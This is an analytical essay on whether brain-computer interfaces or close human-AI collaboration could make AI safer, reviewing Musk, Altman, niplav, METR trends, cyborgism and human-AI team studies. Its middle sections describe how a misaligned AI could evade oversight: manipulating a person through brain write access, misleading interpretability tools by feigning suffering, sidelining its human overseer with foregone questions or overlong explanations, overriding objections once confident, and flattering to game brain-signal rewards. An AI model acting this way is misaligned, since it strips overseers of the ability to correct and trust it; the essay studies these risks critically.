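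An update can help a person rather than injure them. Harrell's decoder retrains itself constantly, and these changes help him because they follow what he was trying to say. A forced change looks more like an injury when it removes an ability or memory the person relied on, they did not agree to it, and they cannot go back to the earlier version. By that standard, deleting years of notes that a user had checked and approved would be worse than changing how a chatbot writes new answers, because only the notes meet the endorsement conditions.

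*The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (Bye and Kuhlmann, 2026) describes the protests that followed when OpenAI retired its GPT-4o chatbot model in 2026, affecting an estimated 800,000 users. The paper argues that users' distress was a coherent response to a real loss, because OpenAI had drawn them into a continuous way of working and then withdrawn it, though critics saw the complaints as signs of unhealthy attachment. Few of those users could show that GPT-4o was part of their minds on Clark and Chalmers's conditions, since OpenAI could change the model's answers at any time. They could still fairly have asked for notice, a way to export what they had stored, and time to adjust. Someone with an implant would have a stronger claim to the same things, because switching to a competitor could mean another operation.

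## Whether merging with AI would make AI safer

Patient 6 valued her implant because it helped her live with epilepsy. Elon Musk and Sam Altman have a different reason for joining people to machines. They think a merge may be humanity's best chance of surviving AI that is smarter than people. For that to work, the person has to survive the merge, and the merge has to change what the AI does or who controls it.

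### Musk's third layer

Musk explained his reasoning to the blogger Tim Urban, who published it in 2017 in Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*. In his account, the brain's limbic system drives emotion and appetite, and its cortex does most of the reasoning. An implant would connect both to a "tertiary layer", a personal AI running in the cloud. Musk told Urban that this AI would be "you", not "some thing that you offload to". He expects people to speak of its ideas as their own, just as they say "I'm hungry" rather than "my limbic system is hungry".

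His argument has five premises:

1. AI will greatly surpass human intelligence, and nobody can stop people from building it.
2. The more separate such an AI is from people, the more likely it is to turn on them.
3. Separation depends on bandwidth, because an AI that has to wait for someone's thumbs on a phone will go ahead without them.
4. With enough bandwidth, the AI would be a layer of the person and not another party.
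5. If billions of people had such a layer, no single person or AI could easily overpower the rest.

Musk concludes that people should build high-bandwidth brain interfaces before superintelligent AI gets too far ahead.

The comparison with the limbic system is better than it first looks, because the cortex is much more intelligent, yet much of its activity serves the limbic system's drives for food, comfort and company. Perhaps a third, even more intelligent layer could serve both. But the cortex and the limbic system evolved together in animals whose survival depended on both, and no such process shapes a commercial AI model. *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* (2021), by the pseudonymous writer niplav, makes a related objection that people fear a more intelligent system with different goals, and the limbic system is not a good model of one.

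Premise 4 has some support from neuroscience. About 200 million nerve fibers connect the two halves of the brain. When surgeons cut them to treat severe epilepsy, each half can sometimes answer questions that the other cannot, and one hand may undo what the other has just done. So a fast connection does seem to help two parts act as one. But the halves also share a body, a history and nearly all their interests. An equally fast link between two people who wanted different things might only speed up their disagreements without resolving them.

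Premise 5 requires very wide adoption. Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, predicts that the technology's wealthy owners will keep it for themselves. That is a guess about their motives, but wide adoption is a long way off regardless. Musk told Urban that people without disabilities might use the device in eight to ten years. Ramez Naam, a technologist whom Urban also interviewed, thought it might take 50 years. MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don’t Believe It* rejected Musk's forecast outright. Musk's ten years end in 2027, and Neuralink's implants are still research devices. He concludes that the interface must arrive in time, so the delay weakens his own argument.

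Urban asked whether a computer would still think far faster than a person with an implant. Musk agreed that it would and said a merge would not solve every problem, but he called merging "directionally correct".

### One team

Altman (2017), in *The Merge*, relies less on bandwidth. His argument is about rivalry:

1. Unless people destroy themselves first, they will build superhuman AI.
2. Two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, because only one can be.
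3. Members of a single team who care about one another's well-being can avoid that conflict.
4. A merge would put people and AI on one team.

Altman concludes that a merge is probably the best case. In the alternative he describes, humans start up digital intelligence and then fade into a side branch of evolution.

Caring prevents the conflict in premise 3, but premise 4 gives no reason why merging would produce it. An AI that cared about everyone's well-being would be safe without merging, while connecting an uncaring AI to someone's cortex would leave it dangerous. Premise 2 also assumes that the AI wants to be dominant, which alignment research tries to prevent.

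Altman's own examples make the difficulty worse. In 2017 he thought the merge had already begun, because phones told people what to do and social media feeds determined how they felt. He admitted he had been "extremely addicted" to the internet. In these cases the person and the software were closely coupled, but the software optimized for what its makers had chosen, and the person did most of the adapting. He also counted close friendship with a chatbot as a possible merge, so his argument doesn't support implants in particular.

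Altman's later statements are milder. Torres quotes a 2025 blog post in which Altman wrote that "the merge happens slowly", and a May 2026 post saying that OpenAI wants tools to "augment and elevate people", not replace them. Such tools are what Borg and Sandberg call enhancement, in which the AI remains separate.

Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) raises a stranger possibility, mostly from science fiction, that a merge might fuse many people into fewer minds. That would end conflict between the parties by leaving fewer of them, but most people want a team whose members remain separate.

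### Keeping up

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, defended the merge in early 2024 in Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*. His argument concerns people's ability to follow events more than the AI's motives:

1. Personal AI will give everyone the equivalent of a company of expert workers, then a much larger one, and the results will come faster than unaided people can understand them.
2. Firm limits on AI would require governments to police software all over the world.
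3. Earlier technologies, above all writing, made new kinds of thinking possible.
4. Augmenting the brain is probably the only way for people to keep up.

He concludes that people should be free to augment themselves and expects them to use mostly devices that need no surgery. He adds that a closer link could give AI access to tacit knowledge, the skills and hunches that people use but can't write down.

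Ball acknowledges that nobody knows whether these technologies would let people keep pace with AI, but he writes that people may lose their primacy if they don't try. He also allows that a better user interface might be enough. If so, premise 4 supports better software as much as it supports neural devices.

He worries most that people may not really be able to refuse, since those who merge would outcompete those who don't. D. Scott Phoenix predicted much the same at TED 2026, according to the Center for Genetics and Society (2026). He compared refusing a brain chip to refusing a smartphone, and said the advantages would be "hard to compete with". He may be right, but competitive pressure would lead people to adopt a technology whether or not it made anyone safer.

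### What "merge" could mean in practice

niplav looked for a written explanation of how merging with an AI would make it safe and could not find one. The 2021 essay therefore sets out some possibilities. The person could supply values, by rating the outcomes an AI proposes through an implant while the AI looks for ways to reach the best-rated ones. The person could supply some of the thinking. For instance, a human with an implant might do the long-term planning, where a bad goal would do the most harm, and leave short-term steps to the machine. Or the person could have the power to overrule the AI's choices.

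All of these are clear enough to build in principle, and a person with a keyboard could do all of them more slowly. niplav's main objection follows from this: most proposals for a merge are proposals for faster interaction. People who don't know how to supervise an AI so that it stays safe won't learn how by supervising it twice as fast.

niplav concedes that more interaction can become a different kind of interaction. Someone who could follow an AI's reasoning as it happened might notice a suspicious step that they would miss in a written summary. The split-brain patients are another reason to think that bandwidth can matter in kind. But a proposal that depends on such a change should say at what bandwidth it happens and why the AI's goals would come out better for it. Neither Musk nor Altman has done so.

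### How many months a faster interface would buy

Even a mere speed-up might help for a while. Suppose an interface makes people *k* times better at supervising AI, and AI's ability doubles at regular intervals. After *d* doublings, the AI is 2^d times as capable, so it has used up the advantage when 2^d = k. The number of doublings is therefore

d = log₂ k

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has measured one such doubling time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, 2026) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it would complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In January 2026, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, with an uncertainty range of 107 to 161 days. Counting only from 2024, the estimate was 89 days.

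| Improvement from the interface | Doublings it offsets | Time gained at 131 days per doubling | Time gained at 89 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.6 | 2.5 months | 1.7 months |
| 2 times | 1 | 4.3 months | 2.9 months |
| 10 times | 3.3 | 14 months | 10 months |
| 100 times | 6.6 | 29 months | 19 months |

The advantage from a twofold improvement would last about four months, less time than it usually takes to recruit people for an implant trial. The advantage from a hundredfold improvement would last about two and a half years, but nothing in the record of BCIs suggests that such an improvement is possible. To keep the advantage permanently, people would need an interface that doubled their abilities every four months or so.

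The doubling time looks fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The time horizons changed much more, but the calculation doesn't use them.

A time horizon may not be the right measure of ability here. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems that a program can score, and an AI that can do jobs twice as long may not be twice as hard to supervise. Naam, the technologist Urban interviewed, also thinks the benchmark exaggerates progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he uses internal company data to estimate that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, and that OpenAI's figure has grown much more slowly than the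 forecasts. If progress is slower, the advantage from an interface would last longer. For example, if AI ability doubled once a year, a twofold improvement from an interface would last a year, which would be a real benefit if someone used that year to solve the underlying problem.

### The human as the slow step

The calculation above treats the person as a supervisor. If the person also does part of the work, as in most ideas of a merge, their speed limits the whole system. Let *h* be the share of the original working time that must go through the person, *s* the factor by which the interface speeds them up, and *m* the factor by which AI speeds up everything else. Then

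total speed-up = 1 / (h/s + (1 − h)/m)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a fifth of the work needs the person, h is 0.2, and the total speed-up is at most 1/0.2, or five, even if the AI does the rest instantly. An implant that doubled the person's speed would raise that limit to ten.

| Speed-up of the AI's part | With a person at normal speed | With a person at double speed | With AI doing everything |
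|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.6 times | 5.6 times | 10 times |
| 100 times | 4.8 times | 9.3 times | 100 times |
| No limit | 5 times | 10 times | No limit |

These numbers support the best argument for neural interfaces, but also a serious argument against relying on them. When the AI is very fast, nearly all the delay comes from the person, so doubling the person's speed nearly doubles the output. But a competitor who removes the person gains far more, and the gap widens as the AI improves. niplav warns that AI-only systems could outcompete merged ones for this reason. The Conversation published a similar warning in 2017, when Musk's idea was new, that people might be useful in a merged system at first, but there would be less and less reason to include them.

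Halving the share of work that goes to the person also raises the ceiling to ten, without surgery. A company could do this by sending people only the decisions that most need them. They would then see less of what the AI does, but an implant would not let them see everything at a hundred times normal speed either. The evidence on throughput also suggests that for able-bodied people the limit is deliberate thinking, and a faster output channel would not double the speed of that.

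Something like this bottleneck may already be visible. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), employees of the AI company Anthropic guessed in informal polls that its latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, while METR estimated that the company as a whole was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Still, the formula predicts a gap in that direction when some steps stay slow, whether human decisions or long computations.

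### Whether the biological part would still matter

The computer scientist Hugo de Garis takes this reasoning further. He argues that merging is pointless if the electronic part of the merged mind has vastly more processing power than the brain, because the result is hardly different from a pure AI. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who favors connecting brains to computers, has argued that it would keep people level with AI for only a couple of extra decades. Torres reports that Musk himself expects biological intelligence to become less than 1% of all intelligence on Earth, which has a similar implication.

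De Garis's argument shows that the brain would contribute little of the thinking, but it doesn't show that the brain would have no authority, because a small part can control a large system. A rudder can steer a ship because the ship responds mechanically, but a minister who reads one page in a thousand can set a department's policy only if its officials are willing to follow it. Human control of a merged mind would likewise depend on whether a much more capable AI went on deferring to its slow human part, which is the alignment problem again.

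*Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) describes a version of merging that avoids the difficulty. An artificial extension based on the brain's architecture, and integrated gradually, might keep roughly human values. But nobody knows how to build such an extension, and current AI models work quite differently from the brain.

For now, the human part of a merged system would still contribute something. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is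 evidence for keeping people involved in decisions that need judgment. It doesn't show how long people will stay better at such tasks, or that they need an implant to contribute.

### A route into the brain and a reason to use it

Merging requires write access to the brain, and niplav's most alarming objection is that a misaligned AI could use it. An AI on an ordinary computer has to persuade people with words and pictures. People have some defenses against that, because they have always lived among others who tried to manipulate them. The brain has no comparable defenses against direct stimulation of its neurons. Designers could restrict the AI to writing a few bits to one small region, but niplav doubts that this would contain the effects, since brain regions are densely connected. The restriction would also make the merge much more limited.

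An AI with only read access to the brain could not take it over this way, although it would learn more about how people react. It could still influence the person through whatever they look at. niplav imagines someone using software to view the inner workings of a neural network. An AI that understood both the software and human psychology might arrange its internals to mislead the viewer, for example by appearing to suffer from its confinement.

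niplav's other worry is about motive. An AI that pursues almost any goal does better if nobody can interfere, so an AI with the wrong goal has a reason to remove a human who can overrule it. Removing the human need not mean violence. The AI could send them only questions with foregone answers, or make its explanations so long that they stop reading.

People who favor a merge can correctly answer that every supervisor with an off switch creates the same motive, so the problem isn't specific to BCIs. But a merge changes how the AI could act on that motive, because it puts the supervisor's brain within the AI's reach. Musk could also answer that the AI would be the person, so there would be no separate AI to have a motive. That assumes what the argument was supposed to establish. As niplav puts it, the AI would have to be aligned already, or at least not be a maximizer, a system that pushes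 its goal as far as it can.

Today's language models are not clearly maximizers, and niplav assumed a maximizer mainly because other kinds of goal-seeking lacked a good mathematical theory. An AI that mostly behaved well but drifted in small ways would have less reason to get rid of its human part. Merging might help if it let people notice and correct the drift sooner. It would then be an extra safeguard on an AI that was already nearly safe, which is a much smaller benefit than Musk or Altman claimed.

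### Training AI on brain data

The proposals grouped as alignment aid don't try to merge people with AI. They need only read access, so they avoid the worst of the takeover problem.

The simplest proposal would use brain recordings as a more detailed approval signal than a yes or no. This requires a sensor comfortable enough for long sessions and a decoder that infers people's reactions from its readings. Such a decoder could be faster and more detailed than a questionnaire, but it is hard to show that it is more accurate, because its training labels come mostly from people reporting how they feel.

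There has been some progress in using brain signals to guide AI models. *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (2026) trained a classifier to estimate from scalp recordings whether people were satisfied with computer-generated images, and found that EEG could predict satisfaction. An image generator used these estimates to adapt its output while people were looking at it. This steered the model during use but did not change its underlying goals, and the project was meant mainly for people who cannot easily speak or type. *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (2025) is related work on agents that learn from a watching person's brain activity, though its subtitle describes it as only "a step towards" that aim.

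Researchers could easily test whether this beats cheaper methods. A comment on the 2023 neurotechnology workshop report suggests that a crude signal of disgust or fear from several people might be more trustworthy than feedback from another AI, and that a smartwatch measuring skin response might be enough. Any such test should also include a simple form on which people rate an answer for humor, taste and accuracy.

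Value learning is more ambitious. An AI would use neural data to work out what people care about in general, including things they have never put into words. The workshop's participants imagined collecting a very large set of recordings and either labeling them with the values they express or letting software look for patterns. This would work best if the brain stored a person's ultimate goals separately from their habits and plans. niplav thinks that unlikely, and no one has found such a store. A smoker's brain responds strongly to a cigarette even if the smoker sincerely wishes not to want it, and researchers couldn't tell from the recording alone whether the craving or the wish is the smoker's value.

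Rewarding an AI for a brain signal is also risky. A model trained to produce brain activity that looks like satisfaction may learn to do so in whatever way is easiest, and flattering people is often easier than answering them correctly. Another idea from the workshop was to deploy such sensors to all of humanity to measure well-being, which would give the AI an enormous number of people from whom to learn what produces the signal.

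A third proposal is to train AI to imitate brain activity as well as language. Text shows the result of thinking but very little of the process, so a model that also had to predict brain activity might learn to think in a more human way. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes training large general-purpose models directly on human brain data. The main technical obstacle is getting enough meaningful data. In half an hour an average typist produces under 8,000 bits of text, while 256 electrodes like Harrell's take nearly 14 billion samples. Nobody knows what fraction of those samples would help a model learn how the person reasons. A model that imitates people well on familiar problems may also behave quite differently from them on new ones, which matter most for safety.

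With present methods, recording single neurons across large areas of the brain would also destroy many neurons. A reply under the workshop report cites the "butcher number", the number of neurons destroyed for each one recorded. It is about 200 for the Utah array and about 2.5 for Neuropixels, a newer probe that has had limited use in people.

### Why more data can make an AI harder to correct

Some designs for safe AI depend on the AI being unsure what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, models a machine that can act at once or let a person decide. The machine has an incentive to let the person decide because the person may have information it lacks. That incentive weakens as the machine becomes more certain, so an AI that learns more about people may serve them better but have less reason to defer to them.

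Suppose an AI is considering an action worth +10 to a woman if she wants it and −10 if she doesn't, and the AI puts the probability that she wants it at *p*. Suppose too that when asked, she gives the right answer 90% of the time, because people get tired or misread the question. The expected values are

acting at once: 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

asking her: 0.9 × 10p − 0.1 × 10(1 − p) = 10p − 1

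At p = 0.6, acting is worth 2 and asking is worth 5, so the AI asks. If access to her brain recordings raises p to 0.99, acting is worth 9.8 and asking is worth 8.9, so the AI acts without asking. It stops asking once p passes 0.9, because it is then more confident in its own estimate than in her answers.

If the AI's confidence is justified, she loses nothing on average and is spared some questions. But if the decoder has learned the wrong thing, for example by mistaking excitement for approval, the AI will be confident and wrong. When she objects, it has grounds to treat her objection as one of the 10% of cases in which she is mistaken, because its recording of her brain looks like better evidence than her word. An ordinary AI that misjudged her would have no such recording to weigh against her objection.

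Designers could still use brain data if they made the AI stay uncertain about what the signals mean, however many it collects, or made her spoken refusal final regardless of p. But the extra data doesn't provide either protection, and a system that treats it as a direct view of her values will tend to remove both.

### Better researchers, and the 2023 workshop

The remaining hope is that neurotechnology could make people better at alignment research. niplav lists faster lookup of facts, a working memory that holds about 11 items instead of the usual seven or so, and the ability to send a colleague a complicated idea whole. Nearly all of this needs write access to the brain, and sending an idea whole also needs an understanding of how brains store ideas, which doesn't exist. The closest result so far is medical, and it is still far from making a healthy scientist more insightful. Robert Hampson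 and colleagues (2018) stimulated the hippocampus of people with epilepsy, using patterns modeled on each person's own successful memories, and improved their recall in simple tests by roughly a third.

Neural interfaces that help safety researchers would also help people who are building more powerful AI. If both groups speed up equally, niplav argues, the benefit for safety is about zero. A company focused on alignment could reserve the devices for safety researchers, but that would be hard if it had investors and patients. Enhancement might also make people wiser, or at least quicker to understand arguments about risk, though many of the people now building advanced AI are already very intelligent and have reached different conclusions.

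AI assistants have started to speed up research without brain implants. Infobae reports that METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, while stressing how uncertain the figure was, and that staff used the models mainly as assistants. Safety researchers can use the same tools, so an implant program has to offer something that software doesn't. niplav ended up somewhat more favorable to BCI research than before, but still thought that work such as interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, was a better use of the effort.

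The January 2023 workshop reached a similar impasse, although its participants wanted neurotechnology to succeed. Its rankings put the most beneficial approaches last for feasibility and speed. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* gives definitions that make these rankings hard to use as forecasts. Participants judged each approach's benefit as if it were certain to succeed, and ignored when AI would arrive. They judged feasibility as if good enough devices already existed. Each group also ranked only one of the variables, so no group assessed an approach as a whole.

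Participants discussed what to do if AI came first. They considered slowing AI down, which they expected to be difficult because it went against financial and personal incentives, and funding the technologies that could be ready soonest. One reply under the report cites an estimate by Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording that the number of neurons scientists can record at once doubles about every 7.4 years. If AI's time horizon kept doubling at METR's 131-day pace, it would double about 20 times in the time it took the number of recorded neurons to double once.

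## Thinking together with language models, without implants

People can already think together with an AI using a keyboard and a screen, without the long wait for better implants. Researchers have studied this in experiments on thousands of people, and no proposed merger of minds and AI has been tested on that scale. Most of these experiments measure how well people think with an AI, and a few measure how well they think after losing access to it.

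### The cyborgism loop

Kees and Janus (2023), in *Cyborgism*, set out a research agenda in which a human steers a language model step by step and does not delegate to an autonomous agent. They wanted to speed up alignment research without building the kind of AI they feared. The agenda relies on base models, which developers have trained only to predict text, before the further training that turns them into assistants. The procedure is a loop:

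1. The human supplies some text, such as the start of a story, a comment thread or an instruction manual.
2. The model proposes several continuations.
3. The human picks one, perhaps changing a few words, or rejects them all and asks for more.
4. The chosen text joins the prompt, and the model continues from there. The human can return to any earlier point and start a new branch.

Janus built a program called Loom to make this quicker. It shows continuations side by side and saves every branch in a tree. Janus usually generated fewer than five continuations at a time, but sometimes as many as 100. Janus seldom let the model write more than a paragraph before choosing again. The largest tree reached about 10,000 pages, and its longest branch was about 300 pages.

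Janus wrote very little of this by hand and steered mostly by choosing among continuations. Picking one of five equally likely continuations conveys 2.3 bits, and picking one of 100 conveys 6.6. A single choice conveys little information about what the human wants, but a 300-page branch with three five-way choices per page adds up to about 2,100 bits.

Base models wander off topic, lose track of long documents and invent facts. A company selling a chatbot has to suppress these behaviors. Kees and Janus preferred to keep them and have the human supply the missing direction, because a model whose output varies wildly occasionally produces an excellent idea, and a researcher can discard the rest.

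### Who does the steering

In the safety argument, an agent is something whose preferences influence its thinking at many points. Each influence is small, but they all push in the same direction, so together they determine where the thinking ends up. A base model predicts how a text will probably continue and has no preference about the outcome. Kees and Janus argue that when a human works with a base model, "the human is the only one steering". If the human worked with an autonomous agent instead, the agent's preferences could also influence the result, and they would be hidden inside a neural network.

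But a person who steers a model by choosing among its continuations can choose only from those it generates. Suppose one continuation in 100 goes in the direction a researcher wants. If she generates five, she has a 5% chance of seeing one that does, and even if she generates 100, her chance is only 63%. Or suppose 80% of the continuations lean toward one side of an argument, and she always picks the best written one without checking which side it favors. About 80% of her finished text will lean that way, without anyone having planned it.

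Suggestions can also change what people think. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favor one answer, and it shifted both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterward. The participants had much less practice than Janus and saw one suggestion at a time, so the effect on an experienced Loom user could be smaller.

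Janus's account of Loom's origin shows that a person and a language model can both steer a text. While Janus was using GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, to write fiction, a character mentioned a "Loom Space", and Janus prompted another character to ask about it. On one branch, the model produced an operating manual for a "Loom of Time", which described an interface for weaving stories together. Janus later built something like it. The manual matched a problem Janus had been thinking about and would not have appeared without Janus's selections, but Janus had not expected a manual.

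The argument gives fairly good reason to think that a base model won't pursue a hidden plan through a long session. It gives much less reason to think that the human determines the content, because a model can steer the text without having a goal.

Kees and Janus acknowledge part of this. They write that nobody has a formal account of agency good enough to confirm that the agency comes from the human, and they expect a constant temptation to automate the human's part. They give the example of a missile, which better fins and sights make more accurate up to a point, after which the easiest improvement is a computer that lets the missile aim itself. Records of a researcher's choices in Loom would be good training data for a model that makes those choices alone.

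They also acknowledged that the evidence of benefit was mostly anecdotal. Janus reported that GPT-3 had not been a massive direct help with alignment research, and valued the practice mainly for what it taught about language models. In 2020, for example, Janus was writing about why models do better when they reason step by step, roughly two years before the idea became widely known.

### The agenda after the arrival of agents

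Since 2023, AI companies have trained their models to have much of the persistence and direction that cyborgism wanted humans to supply. *Building AI Research Fleets* (January 2025) urged AI safety researchers to organize their work around large groups of specialized agents. It lists *Cyborgism* as further reading but expects nearly the opposite relationship, in which "the prompter will become the prompted" because agents run the projects and ask people for guidance.

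In *My agents are working. Are yours?*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic and not the philosopher Andy Clark, describes starting several research agents from a coffee shop and then going hiking while they read thousands of papers and wrote reports. A Loom user makes a choice every paragraph, while someone who picks the best of four 20-page reports makes only one choice, worth two bits of information, for 20 pages of text.

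Opinions differ on how far this will go. In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark (2026) estimates a better than 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports on a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It notes that some observers take the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

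Agents have weakened the case for cyborgism in two ways. First, a human slows the work most when the model must wait for them at every paragraph, as it does in cyborgism. Second, the safety argument for cyborgism, that only the human has preferences, applies only to base models, which are hard to obtain. A comment on *the compleat cybornaut* (2023), a primer on the method, quotes OpenAI as offering the base version of GPT-4 only to a limited group of researchers. Most people who think step by step with AI today use assistants trained to pursue goals, so the argument no longer holds for them.

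The community around the idea stayed small. The AI Alignment Forum's topic page, *Cyborgism*, is still a stub that lists later posts on subjects such as interface design and the psychology of language models. Kees (Nicholas Kees Dupuis) now builds tools for AI-assisted group discussions.

Janus argued that people who spend long hours with a model become its best overseers, because they develop detailed expectations and notice when the model departs from them. This claim, which nobody seems to have tested, may matter more now than in 2023. If it is right, companies that run fleets of agents should want some staff who still work with the models line by line.

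### Aligning the pair

*AI as Part of Self*, a 2026 position paper by Gutoreva and colleagues, also argues that people and AI should think together. It argues that we should align the human-AI pair, and that this requires co-regulation, in which each continually shapes the other's thinking and "neither party fully controls the epistemic outcome", meaning what they end up believing. Kees and Janus would count this shared control as a failure, because they wanted the human to have all the control.

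Gutoreva and colleagues describe a pair in which the human sets goals, interprets the context and makes the value judgments, while the AI finds patterns in large amounts of data and explores what would happen under different assumptions. Each also limits the other. For example, the AI has to justify its claims, show its sources and signal when it is unsure, and the human has to keep evaluating its output.

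The paper's best reason for studying the person and the AI together is that an AI can influence someone's reasoning before they start to deliberate. A news feed, for example, selects the stories a reader will think about. The paper borrows the name "System 0" for this influence, by analogy with psychology's fast System 1 and slow System 2, but notes that the idea still lacks direct empirical support. Testing the AI by itself can miss the harm. A diagnostic program might be right 95% of the time and still worsen a hospital's care if doctors stop examining patients carefully once they have read its answer.

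However, the pair is the wrong unit for some problems. A fraudster and an AI assistant could regulate each other well and still harm people outside the pair. While Jack Clark was hiking, no human was there to co-regulate his agents, so their safety depended on the agents themselves and on whatever limits their makers had set. Gutoreva and colleagues accept that claims based on chatbots may not apply to agents that work for long periods.

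They suggest two ways to measure how tightly a pair is coupled. One is the mutual information between the human's decisions H and the AI's decisions A over repeated interactions:

I(H; A) = Σ P(h, a) log₂ [ P(h, a) / (P(h) P(a)) ]

This is the number of bits that the AI's decision reveals about the human's. It is zero if the two are unrelated. For yes-or-no decisions that split evenly, it reaches one bit whether the human always copies the AI or always does the opposite.

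High mutual information doesn't require coupling. Suppose a doctor and an AI read the same scans, half of which show a disease. Each is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 90.5% of the scans, which gives 0.55 bits of mutual information, even if they have never seen each other's answers. An experimenter would have to subtract this shared knowledge of the truth before attributing the rest to influence.

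The other proposed measure is how far people's answers differ from the AI's suggestions under matched conditions. It has a similar weakness, because someone who agrees with a correct suggestion may have copied it or worked out the answer themselves. Experimenters can separate the two by having the AI sometimes give wrong answers. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) did this with 1,372 people and a set of reasoning puzzles. Compared with people who had no AI, participants were about 25 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. The puzzles were short and had tempting wrong answers, so people may be more careful with decisions that affect their own lives.

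Gutoreva and colleagues have not tried either measure on real pairs. They say that their framework has not been directly validated, that making co-regulation measurable is an open challenge, and that without such experiments the framework describes what happens but does not explain it. Their argument for studying pairs is reasonable, but they have not yet provided evidence that co-regulated pairs are safer.

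### Whether the pair beats its members

Researchers who study team performance distinguish augmentation, in which a person does better with the AI than without it, from synergy, in which the pair does better than either the person or the AI alone. A company deciding whether to keep people involved in a task needs to know about synergy, unless it has legal or ethical reasons to keep them anyway.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Human-AI pairs outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), a fairly large effect. But they did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

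The average combined two opposite results. Human-AI pairs outperformed both the person and the AI when the person was the better of the two (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate this, with the same setup and AI accuracy in both. The third row comes from a later trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, in which 50 doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4.

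| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Diagnosing written cases | 74% | About 90% | 76% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. Someone who knows birds can tell when the program has confused two species, but someone who can barely detect a fake hotel review has no basis for overruling the program and does so at the wrong times. If this is right, synergy will become rarer as AI improves, because AI will outperform people at more tasks, as it already does at detecting fake reviews.

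Most of those experiments predate today's chatbots and asked people to choose between fixed options. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found much the same pattern in a new analysis limited to generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. Pairs beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, so the average assisted person did better than about 70% of unassisted people. Among the 171 results that also included the AI alone, pairs scored 0.35 standard deviations below the person or the AI alone, whichever did better.

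AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and humans checked only 30 papers at each stage. The results also varied greatly, and about 93% of that variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular job. However, two almost entirely separate sets of studies produced the same result, which makes a fluke unlikely.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a large trial, shows that people using language models can do much worse than the models alone. The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5%, which was worse than a control group who used whatever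 they normally would, such as a search engine. Users often left out important symptoms or failed to pick the right answer from the several the model mentioned. The participants were imagining an illness and the models were from 2024, so real patients with newer models might do better.

In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Dell'Acqua and colleagues asked 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Compared with individuals working without AI, individuals with AI scored 0.37 standard deviations higher, and pairs without AI scored 0.24 higher. Pairs with AI scored 0.39 higher, hardly better than individuals with AI. The study did not score the AI by itself, so it shows that people did better with AI than without it (augmentation), but not whether people with AI did better than AI alone (synergy).

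Pairs might do better if they divided the work differently. In most experiments the AI gives an answer and the person decides whether to accept it, so both do the whole task. In the update by Vaccaro and colleagues, pairs who split the work into different parts had better results on both measures, though that comparison can't show that the split caused the better results. Shared errors are another obstacle. If a scientist and an AI each miss 20% of the flaws in a set of papers and their misses are unrelated, only 4% of the flaws will get past both. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that human and machine judgments may be correlated because both draw on the same literature and assumptions, and in the worst case both would miss the same 20%.

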